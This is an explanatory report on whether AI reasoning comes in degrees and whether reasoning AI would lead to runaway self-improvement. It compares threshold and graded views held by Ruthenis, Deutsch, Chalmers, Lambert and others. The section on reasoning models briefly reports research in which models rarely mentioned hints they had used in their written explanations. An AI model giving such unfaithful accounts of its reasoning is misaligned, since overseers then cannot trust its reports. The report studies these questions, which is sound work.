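# Whether AI Reasoning Comes in Degrees, and Whether It Leads to Runaway Self-Improvement

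## The meaning of reasoning, self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Reasoning means drawing conclusions from information, in one step or in many. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether machines can reason, and in recent years the argument has centred on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People usually treat this as a yes-or-no question. A separate question is how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will progress. If AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement might speed up the next until progress becomes extremely fast, which writers call an intelligence explosion.

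Many people think a yes to the question about reasoning is a reason to expect an intelligence explosion. They argue that designing an AI system is intellectual work, so a machine that can reason about anything can also reason about AI design and produce a better machine, which then designs an even better one. The statistician I. J. Good gave this argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

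Outperforming every engineer at engineering takes much more than the ability to reason. People who think of reasoning as all-or-nothing can easily miss this difference, because they expect any machine that can reason to be capable of all intellectual work, including designing its successor. Those who think reasoning comes in degrees will want to know how much reasoning, and what kind, AI research requires.

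### Reasoning, recall and shortcuts

The definition of reasoning given above is close to one that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) and credits to Ross Taylor. Lambert regards reasoning as a space of skills that can take many forms, and thinks a useful definition should cover both what humans do and what future machines will do. Under this definition, a system can reason without being conscious or working like a brain.

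Inference differs from recall and from a learned shortcut, though all three can produce the same answer. Suppose a puzzle says that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, and asks who is tallest. Someone who saw the puzzle last week may remember that the answer was Ana. Someone who has done many such puzzles may have picked up the habit of naming whoever comes first, which also gives Ana. Someone who reasons combines the two comparisons, infers that Ana is also taller than Carla, and concludes that Ana is tallest.

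The methods give different results when the puzzle changes. Remembering last week's answer doesn't help if the names are new. Naming the first person gives the wrong answer, Ben, if the sentences are in the other order ("Ben is taller than Carla. Ana is taller than Ben"). A right answer alone is therefore weak evidence of how someone reached it, so it makes sense to vary the problem and check whether they still get it right.

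Some shortcuts are also better than others. Suppose the solver picks the one person whose name never follows the word "than". This rule still works with new names, reordered sentences and a chain of twenty people. It fails on "Ben is taller than Carla. Ben is shorter than Ana", where it again picks Ben instead of Ana. One could patch the rule to handle "shorter", then patch it again for the next difficulty, and it is not obvious when the patched rule would count as reasoning. Humans also use both reasoning and shortcuts. Lambert admits to having earned partial credit in coursework by reproducing a half-relevant method from memory.

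### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a program that its developers train to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Fleuret (2023) stresses in *Strange Minds* that developers supply no axioms and no procedure for deduction, and that the program captures the statistical structure of billions of pages. The model acquires any ability to reason during training, so nobody can point to the part of the program that does the inferring to settle whether it reasons, as one could with a program written to solve logic puzzles.

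A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. For the puzzle about heights, it might be "Ana is above Ben, and Ben is above Carla, so Ana is above Carla." Writing this down helps because the model predicts each new word from all the text so far, including its own intermediate results. According to Bergmann's *What is a reasoning model?*, researchers first obtained chains of thought by adding "think step by step" to a question, and found that answers improved significantly.

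Developers then began training language models to work through a problem at length before answering, and models with this extra training are called reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the idea with o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a detailed account of its methods. The main technique is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

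DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero shows the technique in almost its simplest form. The developers began with an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it questions whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics and coding problems. They asked it to write its thoughts in one marked section and its final answer in another, and rewarded it both for correct answers and for keeping to the format. They gave it no examples of good reasoning at this stage, but it learned to write long, complex chains of thought and performed impressively on mathematics and reasoning tasks. It also mixed languages and at times repeated itself endlessly, faults that DeepSeek addressed with a more refined procedure for R1.

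The name "reasoning model" describes this training and the kind of text that results, but doesn't settle how far the model reasons in the sense defined above. Bergmann notes that rewarding the final answer can reinforce faulty steps that happened to lead to a correct one. A chain of thought is also an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. When researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added hints about the correct answer to questions, two reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints in their explanations.

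Many reasoning models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses to think before it answers or acts. OpenAI's o1 and o3 offered low, medium and high. More effort often improves results, but the setting doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Bergmann cites work by Anthropic on tasks where longer reasoning made accuracy worse.

### All-or-nothing and graded properties

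Whether reasoning comes in degrees depends on what kind of property it is. Some properties are all-or-nothing. A whole number is either even or odd, and 7 is no closer to being even than 9 is. Other properties, such as height, vary along a single scale, so given any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence, like physical fitness, varies along many scales and is not a single unified capacity. A weightlifter is stronger than a marathon runner but has less endurance, so which of them is fitter depends on how much strength and endurance should count. By general intelligence, Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean being able to reach many different goals in many different settings. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and worse than humans in others, and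 to make surprising errors even where it excels.

A property can also be graded and still have a point beyond which its effects change sharply. The temperature of water rises smoothly on the stove, and for most of the way the water merely gets hotter. At about 100 degrees Celsius, at sea level, it boils. A reader commenting on an essay about machine intelligence suggested a mathematical parallel: add up a quantity *a*, then *r* times *a*, then *r* times that, and so on without end. For *r* between 0 and 1 the total is

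$$a + ar + ar^2 + ar^3 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}.$$

At *r* = 0.5 the total is 2*a*, at 0.8 it is 5*a*, and at 0.9 it is 10*a*. At *r* = 1 the sum grows without limit, although *r* has risen by only another 0.1. So a sudden leap in what AI systems can accomplish would not show that reasoning is all-or-nothing, because a small increase in a graded ability could also cause one.

In this report, the threshold view is that a system either has general reasoning ability or lacks it, with nothing important in between. The graded view is that systems reason to different degrees, possibly along several dimensions. Someone who holds the graded view can still think that an abrupt change happens at some point on the scale, as when water reaches its boiling point.

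### Words for self-improvement

Writers disagree about what to call AI that improves AI, and about what the terms mean. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the terms proposed since Good and found that most never caught on beyond their inventors. "Recursive self-improvement" did catch on, but with several meanings. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, everyone uses the term for some kind of feedback in which models' capabilities contribute to improving models. Some writers apply it to any such feedback. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others require that the AI do all the work of improvement itself.

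Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the strictest of these meanings, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company wrote. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a much broader meaning, which includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

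People who agree on all the facts about a company can still disagree about whether its AI development counts as recursive self-improvement, because they define the term differently. Suppose coding assistants let a company finish each new model in eight months instead of twelve, and every later model also takes eight months and brings the same proportional improvement. Humans still direct the work. Ord would call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would not, because no AI is building its successor alone. A writer who requires faster-than-exponential growth would not either, because the pace rose once and then held steady.

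In the broad sense used here, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, with or without human involvement. This process can be under way without leading to an intelligence explosion.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. The definition follows Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who chose the concept in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to avoid the confusion over recursive self-improvement. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every twelve months, which is steady exponential growth. If the next doublings take eleven months, then ten, then nine, with the same staff and chips, progress is accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that this could hold for a while and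 then stop, for example if a necessary input ran short.

From here on, "intelligence explosion" means a very rapid escalation of AI capability driven by AI's own research work, with no exact speed implied. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for something much more extreme, AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. Here, "singular growth" refers to that case, in which growth would reach infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model.

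Doubling times show how singular growth differs from other kinds of acceleration. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. These add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the doublings instead take 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, the times are 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and onward. Progress still speeds up forever and eventually outpaces every exponential, but the total time grows without limit, so capability never reaches infinity. Ord thinks recent work has neglected this intermediate kind of growth, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. A model with singular growth would stop matching reality before that point, though capabilities might already have risen enormously by then.

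### Four combinations of views

People hold every combination of views on the two questions. In *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis holds that general intelligence is binary and that capabilities will "skyrocket" once a system has it. Ruthenis allows that this may be less dramatic than runaway self-improvement as usually pictured, and could stall slightly above the human level. The physicist David Deutsch also sees a difference of kind between a system that thinks and one that does not. But his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) argues that human brains can think anything a thinking machine can, given equal speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both. Good expected thinking machines to leave human intelligence behind, but on Deutsch's view they might bring rapid progress without doing so.

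The philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2010 argument Cunningham quotes, treats intelligence as a matter of degree. Chalmers argues that AI somewhat above the human level would lead to AI far above it. His argument relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Lambert also treats intelligence as a matter of degree but rejects Chalmers's forecast. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to making new models, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. For instance, adding more AI agents brings diminishing returns, and companies must still ration their computing power.

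A forecast about runaway self-improvement depends on more than whether reasoning comes in degrees. Ruthenis and Deutsch agree that there is a threshold but disagree about what lies beyond it, while Chalmers and Lambert agree that reasoning comes in degrees but disagree about how much each gain in ability helps to produce the next.

| | Explosion expected | Explosion not expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold view** | Ruthenis: general intelligence is binary, and capabilities jump once a system has it | Deutsch: thinking is a distinct kind of process, but humans can match any thinking machine given equal speed and memory |
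| **Graded view** | Chalmers, quoted by Cunningham: more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence | Lambert, in Interconnects: self-improvement is real, but friction prevents a runaway |

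## Reasoning as an all-or-nothing property

Ruthenis and Deutsch both hold the threshold view, which they took from the theory of computation. Computers have an all-or-nothing property called Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any procedure that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Ruthenis and Deutsch think something similar is true of minds.

### Turing-completeness

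A machine made of a few boxes that hold pebbles can run any program that a laptop can run, though extremely slowly, if the boxes have unlimited size. The machine follows a numbered list of instructions of two kinds. One kind puts a pebble in a box. The other takes a pebble out of a box or, if the box is empty, jumps to another line of the list. To add the contents of box B to box A, the machine takes a pebble from B, puts one in A and returns to the first line, repeating this until B is empty. It can always return by testing a spare box that is kept empty, since an empty box triggers a jump. Repeated addition gives multiplication, and repeated multiplication gives powers.

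If the machine can no longer jump backwards, it goes through its list once and stops. A list of ten instructions then moves at most ten pebbles, and no list is long enough to add every pair of numbers. Being able to jump backwards is what turns this nearly useless machine into a universal, or Turing-complete, one. There are no further ranks above that, because any Turing-complete machine can imitate any other, so they can all compute the same things.

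Some machines fall just short of Turing-completeness but can still do almost everything their owners need. A machine that can repeat a block of instructions, but must fix the number of repetitions before it starts, can add, multiply, sort lists and test whether a number is prime. It isn't Turing-complete because it can't carry out an open-ended search, where nobody can say in advance how long to keep looking.

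### Ruthenis: a planner that can use any model

*A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* begins by claiming that people can imagine and model any mathematical object, and can bundle complicated objects into simpler ones, as when we treat a long run of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. Ruthenis concludes that human understanding is Turing-complete, so if mathematics can describe everything in the universe, people can in principle understand everything in it. Working memory limits us, but Ruthenis regards this as a quantitative limit that pen and paper can largely overcome.

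The next step in the argument is that any agent acting in a world larger than its own mind needs the same ability. Particles, cells and governments follow different rules, and the agent can't know in advance which rules it will meet next. If it can model only some kinds of things, it will eventually get stuck.

Ruthenis thinks general intelligence requires both Turing-completeness and a planning algorithm that can take any model the mind builds and work out how to act on it. For example, suppose you have forgotten tic-tac-toe, and someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily, because you would study the rules, notice that the centre square is valuable and make a plan before playing a single game. An animal, in Ruthenis's account, instead learns what to do about a new fruit by eating it. Since the planner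 needs Turing-completeness, which a system either has or lacks, Ruthenis concludes that general intelligence is binary too.

Such a planner is expected to bring a leap in capability because it can invent a concept, plan with it, and use it to invent the next. A system without one relies on something outside it, such as evolution or a training process, to improve its habits. Ruthenis allows for some delay, because the planner might have little computing power at first, or older habits might override it, as instinct can override people's decisions. Humans with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. But AI might pass through this stage within a few steps of a single training run, since developers already give language models far more computing power than Ruthenis thinks a minimal general intelligence would need.

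### Deutsch: the universal explainer

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) describes a "jump to universality", in which a small change to a system suddenly gives it unlimited reach. *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, explains the idea with numerals. The ancient Greek system could express numbers only up to a certain size. Tallies and Roman numerals have no such limit but become unwieldy as numbers grow. The ten Hindu-Arabic digits, whose values depend on their position, can represent any number.

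Deutsch thinks human minds made a jump of this kind when they began to create explanations. People guess at an explanation, criticise it and guess again, and this procedure isn't limited to a particular subject. A chimpanzee will never understand trigonometry, but Deutsch denies that there is anything humans are similarly unable to understand. He calls anyone or anything that can create explanations this way a "universal explainer".

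In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked his guest why AI would not become fundamentally more intelligent than humans. On hardware, Deutsch answered that brains are Turing-complete, so only speed and memory limit the programs they can run, and that people can use any technology that makes a computer think faster to speed up their own thinking. If mathematical insight turned out to depend on a special piece of brain tissue, he said, an artificial device could compute the signals that the tissue sends and do the same job. On software, he rejected a suggestion he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, that extraterrestrials might have concepts we could never grasp. In the book, he argues that believing in such concepts amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation.

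A laptop is Turing-complete too, but Deutsch believes it doesn't think because it lacks the right program. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons, because people use only a fraction of their memory at any one time. He doesn't believe that present AI is approaching the right program by degrees. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch held that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about anything a person can.

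### Opposite conclusions from one threshold

Ruthenis expects an AI that becomes able to reason to outdo us, because it will have more computing power than a brain and more freedom to rewrite its own habits. In this view, even a slight advantage would let it act faster than people could respond. Deutsch calls it a fallacy to think AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware, and argues that people will use that hardware too. Deutsch cares about which ideas a mind can ever reach, and holds that all universal explainers can reach the same ones.

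They also disagree about what general reasoning involves. Ruthenis thinks it always serves some objective, which the reasoner takes as given. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch sees thinking as primarily a matter of choosing one's motivations. Ruthenis cites probability theory as a sign that there is only one correct way to reason from limited evidence. Deutsch objects that updating probabilities can only choose among existing guesses, not produce new ones. Both are sure that nature contains a sharp line, but they describe it so differently that it becomes less likely either has found one.

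The matter is hard to settle by observation. Ruthenis says a weak general intelligence would look much like a very advanced system without general intelligence, because old habits would still produce most of its behaviour. One proposed test is to train a model only on what people knew up to a certain date, then lead it in small steps through everything discovered later in some obscure branch of mathematics. Each step would be easy, but the model could not get through them all without reusing concepts it had formed along the way. Deutsch is wary of tests for thinking, but has accepted one suggested by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer.

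### A very low bar

The pebble machine is Turing-complete even though a child could build most of it, which suggests that Turing-completeness alone doesn't make a machine very capable. General-purpose computers became Turing-complete decades ago. In the comments on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, cfoster0 argued that we crossed the only sharp line of this kind when we combined a control mechanism with memory. Most of the improvement since then has come from adding memory and finding better programs, and neither has a single threshold. For example, a universal machine can run a brilliant chess program only after someone has found that program.

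Ruthenis answers that computers have the universal modelling ability but lack the universal planner. So cfoster0 brought up AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings. AIXI is as universal as a planner can be. No real computer can run it exactly, but researchers have built approximations, and according to cfoster0 these have not brought gains to match their generality. Other changes have improved AI far more.

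Ruthenis replied that a universal planner is useful only when combined with a rich model of the world and a large stock of habits. If a simple planner worked well without them, programmers would have found it last century and would now use it for everything. This is a reasonable defence, but models of the world and stocks of habits grow by degrees. If the planner is useless without them, much of the difference between a weak mind and a strong one is a matter of degree, even if the planner itself is not.

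The step from Turing-completeness to general intelligence also has a gap, because general intelligence could require Turing-completeness and still come in degrees. Driving legally requires a licence, which a person either has or lacks, but licensed drivers range from very bad to excellent. To close the gap, Ruthenis would have to show that a planner which handles some new models well must be able to handle all of them. The tic-tac-toe example shows only that people can handle one new and very simple game.

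In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called general intelligence a meaningless concept and human generality an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that human brains and the large models behind current AI are both "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported, he described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI. His two statements can both be true, but only if most of the gap to human-level AGI comes from something other than this theoretical ability to learn.

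Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Deutsch, because his threshold is the ability to create explanations, which ordinary computers don't have. But the theory of computation doesn't show that this ability is all-or-nothing, so he needs a separate reason to think it is. In his book he says only that the attributes of a person seem to have arrived together in humans, and that he knows of no plausible argument that they come at different levels. Patel offered a possible counterexample. A cat that has never seen anyone do it climbs on a counter, jumps at a door handle and opens the door, as if it had formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch attributed this to extremely sophisticated inherited programs, the same kind that let a wolf chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen before. Patel replied that if creativity can be bounded in cats, it could be bounded in humans too.

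### Finite memory and unequal speed

The pebble machine needed boxes of unlimited size, but no brain or computer has unlimited memory. Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay could see a binary difference between Turing-complete minds and lesser ones only by imagining infinite memory and speed. Among actual minds, the commenter saw a wide range of abilities, due partly to resources and partly to accumulated knowledge.

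Ruthenis and Deutsch both reply that we can extend our memory. Few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but a patient child can do it on paper. This works because each step involves only a few digits and the child knows the steps beforehand. But a discovery might depend on noticing a pattern across fifty facts that doesn't show in any group of five or six. Someone who can think about only six facts at once could write down all fifty and never see the pattern, while a mind that can hold more might see it immediately. This difference in quantity determines which ideas ever occur to the thinker, so it looks very much like a difference in kind.

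Deutsch can say that brain implants or other aids will one day give people the extra capacity. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily. Forecasters also need to know when the aids will arrive, and they can't work that out from the argument from universality. If AI systems get the better hardware twenty years before people do, the two won't be equal during those years, even if both can eventually understand the same things.

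The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) made a similar point in the comments on his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*. A reader had quoted Deutsch's claim that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". Häggström replied that by this reasoning he couldn't lose a game of chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both of them are universal explainers. The reader objected that Deutsch had never argued anything so silly. The reply is unfair to Deutsch, whose claim is about what people could come to understand and allows for Carlsen winning every game. But Deutsch also writes that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense", and Häggström is right that losing a war to robots would be an important inequality.

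The same reader quoted a follower of Deutsch's ideas, who estimated that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be roughly as useful as a thousand people. The follower meant this to be reassuring. But if the extra power went into speed, the AGI would do forty years of thinking in about two weeks. Humans might eventually be able to understand every thought it had, but it could finish a century of research in about five weeks, much faster than they could follow it.

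Universality is also a poor guide to what individual people can do. Patel cited a survey in which, by his figures, 21 to 24 per cent of American adults had such low literacy that they couldn't add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, unless they had brain damage, but they might have to absorb much of the surrounding culture first. He may well be right, but his answer also means that two universal explainers can differ enormously in what they can do this year, and that kind of difference matters for the speed of AI research.

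### From apes to humans

The best evidence for the threshold view seems to come from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor and brains built on the same plan, but only humans do physics. If such a small biological change made such a large difference, it may have carried our ancestors over a threshold, and a small improvement to an AI might do the same. Ruthenis adds that people can work out what any animal is doing and why, while no animal can do this for us. If minds were just collections of special skills, we should expect to find some animal whose successful behaviour we could never understand. A sceptical commenter answered that we don't know what we don't know. Failing to think of something that humans can't understand is weak evidence that nothing like that exists.

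The main reply to the argument from apes is that culture explains most of the difference between them and humans. According to cfoster0, many animals remember, experiment and build mental models much as we do, but language let humans pool what they learned and pass it on, so knowledge built up over generations without any new mental mechanisms. Another commenter cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's books on cultural evolution to argue that humans became able to handle abstract problems gradually, with the help of inventions such as writing.

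The archaeological record, as Deutsch describes it, fits this reply fairly well. Our ancestors made clothes and campfires before anatomically modern humans existed, and Deutsch counts this as real thinking because nobody can imitate such complex behaviour without understanding what each part is for. Hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis followed. Deutsch blames cultures that trained children so thoroughly to conform that hardly anyone tried anything new, and argues that brains evolved to preserve knowledge and gained little from inventing it. Whether or not that explanation is right, the start of thinking did not bring a burst of progress. People with brains much like those of their Stone Age ancestors made most of the progress from campfires to spacecraft.

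That doesn't explain why humans began to accumulate culture and chimpanzees did not. Ruthenis argues that a species can't have language and culture without general intelligence, and that the two explanations are therefore the same. A commenter who agreed would have expected many more species to have the culture of early hominids if no special ability were needed. Someone else suggested that hands made the difference, because they made tools useful and so rewarded both intelligence and learning from others. The evidence in the exchange doesn't settle which explanation is right. But even if there was a special ability, it could have been modest, and culture could have supplied the rest.

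This considerably weakens the analogy to AI. Developers train language models on a large part of what humans have written, so they start with the accumulated knowledge that our ancestors lacked. If that knowledge produced most of the human leap, there is less reason to expect AI to make a second leap of the same size by acquiring a missing mental ingredient.

### Gradual change with a sudden effect

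The commenter who proposed the series *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … wanted a position between these two. It seemed strange to them to give GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a score of zero for general intelligence, but they also saw some value in treating the property as binary.

The series can describe how a culture accumulates knowledge. Suppose each generation discovers an amount *a* of new knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. If *r* is below 1, knowledge levels off at the sum of the series, *a*/(1 − *r*), where losses equal new discoveries. A species that passes on half of what it knows never gets beyond two generations' worth of discoveries. If *r* is 1, nothing is lost, and knowledge grows by *a* each generation. The value of *r* can exceed 1 if old knowledge helps people find new knowledge. At 1.01, each generation passes on everything it knows plus 1 per cent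 more, in addition to *a*.

Starting from nothing, with *a* = 1, the totals are:

| Value of *r* | After 50 generations | After 500 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 39.5 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 500 | none |
| 1.01 | 64.5 | about 14,400 | none |

After 50 generations, the species with *r* = 0.99 and *r* = 1.01 don't look very different. After 500, one has about 145 times as much knowledge as the other. An observer who first saw them then might well conclude that they had different kinds of mind, although they differ by only 0.02 in *r*, which is a continuous scale. The commenter compared the series to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, but wasn't sure where the critical state between dying out and exploding would fit. That state corresponds to *r* = 1, where every round adds the same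 amount of knowledge.

This shows that a graded ability can produce a sudden leap, but not what *r* is for apes, humans or AI systems, or that a single number could capture it. An all-or-nothing property can also arrive without a leap in capability. Another of Ruthenis's commenters agreed that universality is binary, but expected AI systems to reach it through steady growth in the complexity and generality of what they learn.

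Ruthenis answered that crossing the line would start a new feedback loop, in which the system builds each idea on its own earlier ones. The commenter pointed out that AI development already has feedback loops, since better AI helps researchers make better AI, and saw no reason to expect the new loop to be much more powerful. Ruthenis replied that thinking is faster than experiment, and that existing data may already contain enough to settle many scientific questions. The example was protein folding, where AI found better methods than people had devised by hand. This shows that data can hold patterns nobody has noticed, but the programs learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, so a lot of slow experimental work may have to come first.

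## Reasoning as a matter of degree

Ruthenis and Deutsch are mainly interested in what a mind could do given enough time and memory. Most arguments for the graded view start instead from what minds actually do. Some rely on a definition of intelligence and others on research into animals. Another argument is mathematical and comes from the same theory of computation that inspired the threshold view.

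### Many goals and no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. Even the simplest system that uses information to pursue a goal will succeed in some environment, but no finite system could achieve every goal in every environment. People, for example, do badly in the deep sea and can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Every real system therefore falls between these extremes, so on this definition general intelligence must come in degrees.

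Even if reasoning comes in degrees, we can't necessarily rank all systems from least to most intelligent. Suppose an AI system scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in reading facial expressions, while a person scores 50 and 70. If the two skills count equally, the person leads by 60 to 55, but if mathematics makes up three quarters of the total, the AI leads by 72.5 to 55. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that combines skills into one score, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result. A system that did better at everything would score higher under every formula, but they doubt that AI will overtake humans in this way while its architecture remains so different from ours.

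This is awkward for anyone who draws intelligence as an exponential curve. The vertical axis needs a single quantity, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that without one, intelligence can't grow exponentially. A narrower quantity could still grow exponentially, such as the number of experiments an AI company completes in a month.

They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". The more a mind differs from ours, the stranger it seems, so an octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either.

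Researchers can make an image-recognition program give a picture an absurd label by altering the picture so slightly that people see no difference. Some critics concluded that such programs had never learned the concepts behind the labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments suggested that the programs respond consistently to features that people can't see. People make strange mistakes too, such as falling for optical illusions. These mistakes would look ridiculous to a being immune to the illusions, but nobody thinks they show a lack of general intelligence.

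A single bizarre error or impressive success is weak evidence about an AI system's general intelligence. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with other abilities, but that correlation needn't hold for machines. To learn what a system can do, one has to test it on many kinds of task.

The argument is limited because its conclusion comes largely from its definition. Achieving goals is a measure of results, and a system can get the same result by recall, by a shortcut or by inference. Deutsch could accept that success comes in degrees and still hold that the ability to create explanations doesn't, so answering him requires examining inference itself.

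### Partial understanding in animals and machines

If someone rolls a small metal pellet past a frog, the frog will suck it up as if it were a fly, and it will do the same with a second pellet and a third. A piping plover is more flexible. When a predator approaches its nest, the plover lures the predator away by pretending to have a broken wing, but it stops doing this for a particular animal it has learned is harmless. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) takes this comparison from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who thinks the plover is reasoning because it combines what it sees with what it remembers.

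In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019), the philosopher Cameron Buckner looks for the minimum that rational inference requires. Buckner argues that animals without language can make rational inferences about what to do by judging how similar a new situation is to familiar ones. These judgements can take in more or fewer features of a situation, so on this account rational inference could come in many degrees.

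Daniel Dennett, in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), applied the same idea to machines. A computer's processor doesn't know what arithmetic is, but it reliably adds two numbers when instructed to, so Dennett said it "sorta" understands addition. A chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett admitted that he only sorta understood *E* = *mc*². He saw "no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found", just as there is no principled line between the first apes and their almost-ape ancestors.

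Dennett's reason is that minds consist of parts that have no mind. If each part does a simple job well enough, engineers or evolution can use it to build a slightly cleverer part, and so on. People who insist that understanding is all-or-nothing have to explain how it could arise all at once at some level. Dennett thought this was why they find the mind an insoluble mystery.

Dennett agreed that a blurred line can still separate very different things. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he described evolution as gradual but with plateaus. "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, occupy one plateau. They try things out and repeat whatever brings a reward. "Popperian" creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, occupy a higher one and test options in their heads before acting. Dennett placed some rats in between. A rat can learn to avoid a smell from a single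 bad experience, but experimenters can easily fool it because it relies so heavily on the smell.

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck objected that it isn't obvious how strengthening traits other animals have could produce human behaviour, which seems truly discontinuous with theirs. Dennett conceded this and offered only a sketch of how the transitions might have happened. His in-between creatures make a gradual path plausible, but they don't show that each small change had only a small effect.

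*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (Laukaityte and Colombo, 2025) also rejects a sharp division. It proposes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in language, and counts a transition as inference if one can judge it as more or less rational. A reader, Paul Bello, replied that deliberately working through premises by rules may require capacities that other creatures lack, in which case a continuum would hide the most important difference.

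### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian thinks something definite separates inference from a mere succession of thoughts. In *What is inference?* (2012), he imagines a depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the man isn't inferring anything. According to Boghossian, to infer, he would have to take the first thought to support the second and draw the conclusion for that reason. Boghossian calls this requirement the Taking Condition.

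The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but no ordinary person could infer it from them in one step, because without a proof nobody can see that the axioms support it.

The requirement sounds all-or-nothing, but Boghossian's 2018 paper gives different types of inference numbers that look like a scale:

- **2.0:** The thinker consciously asks what follows from the premises, sees that they support the conclusion and knows why.
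- **1.75:** The thinker sees that the premises support the conclusion but can't say which principle makes it so.
- **1.5:** The conclusion comes at once, as when someone remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet.
- **1.25:** A child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle by a tree and decides that the friend must be hiding somewhere else, but may be unable to think about whether one claim supports another.

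The numbers describe how explicit the reasoning is. Boghossian counts all four types as inference but excludes what animals and machines do, because we don't hold animals and machines responsible for how they reason. The two lower types seem to involve no thought about support, so he says the taking in them is tacit. Similarly, someone who has used a phone for months still follows the steps for unlocking it without thinking about them.

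If taking can be tacit, it is harder to deny that animals and machines reason. *Inferential transitions* distinguishes implicit taking from explicit taking. Implicit taking requires only that rules built into a mind guide it from one language-like thought to the next. Explicit taking also requires that the thinker be disposed to endorse the step. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, likewise looks for an unreflective kind of taking, comparing humans with other animals. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, rejects the taking condition altogether, arguing that it can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

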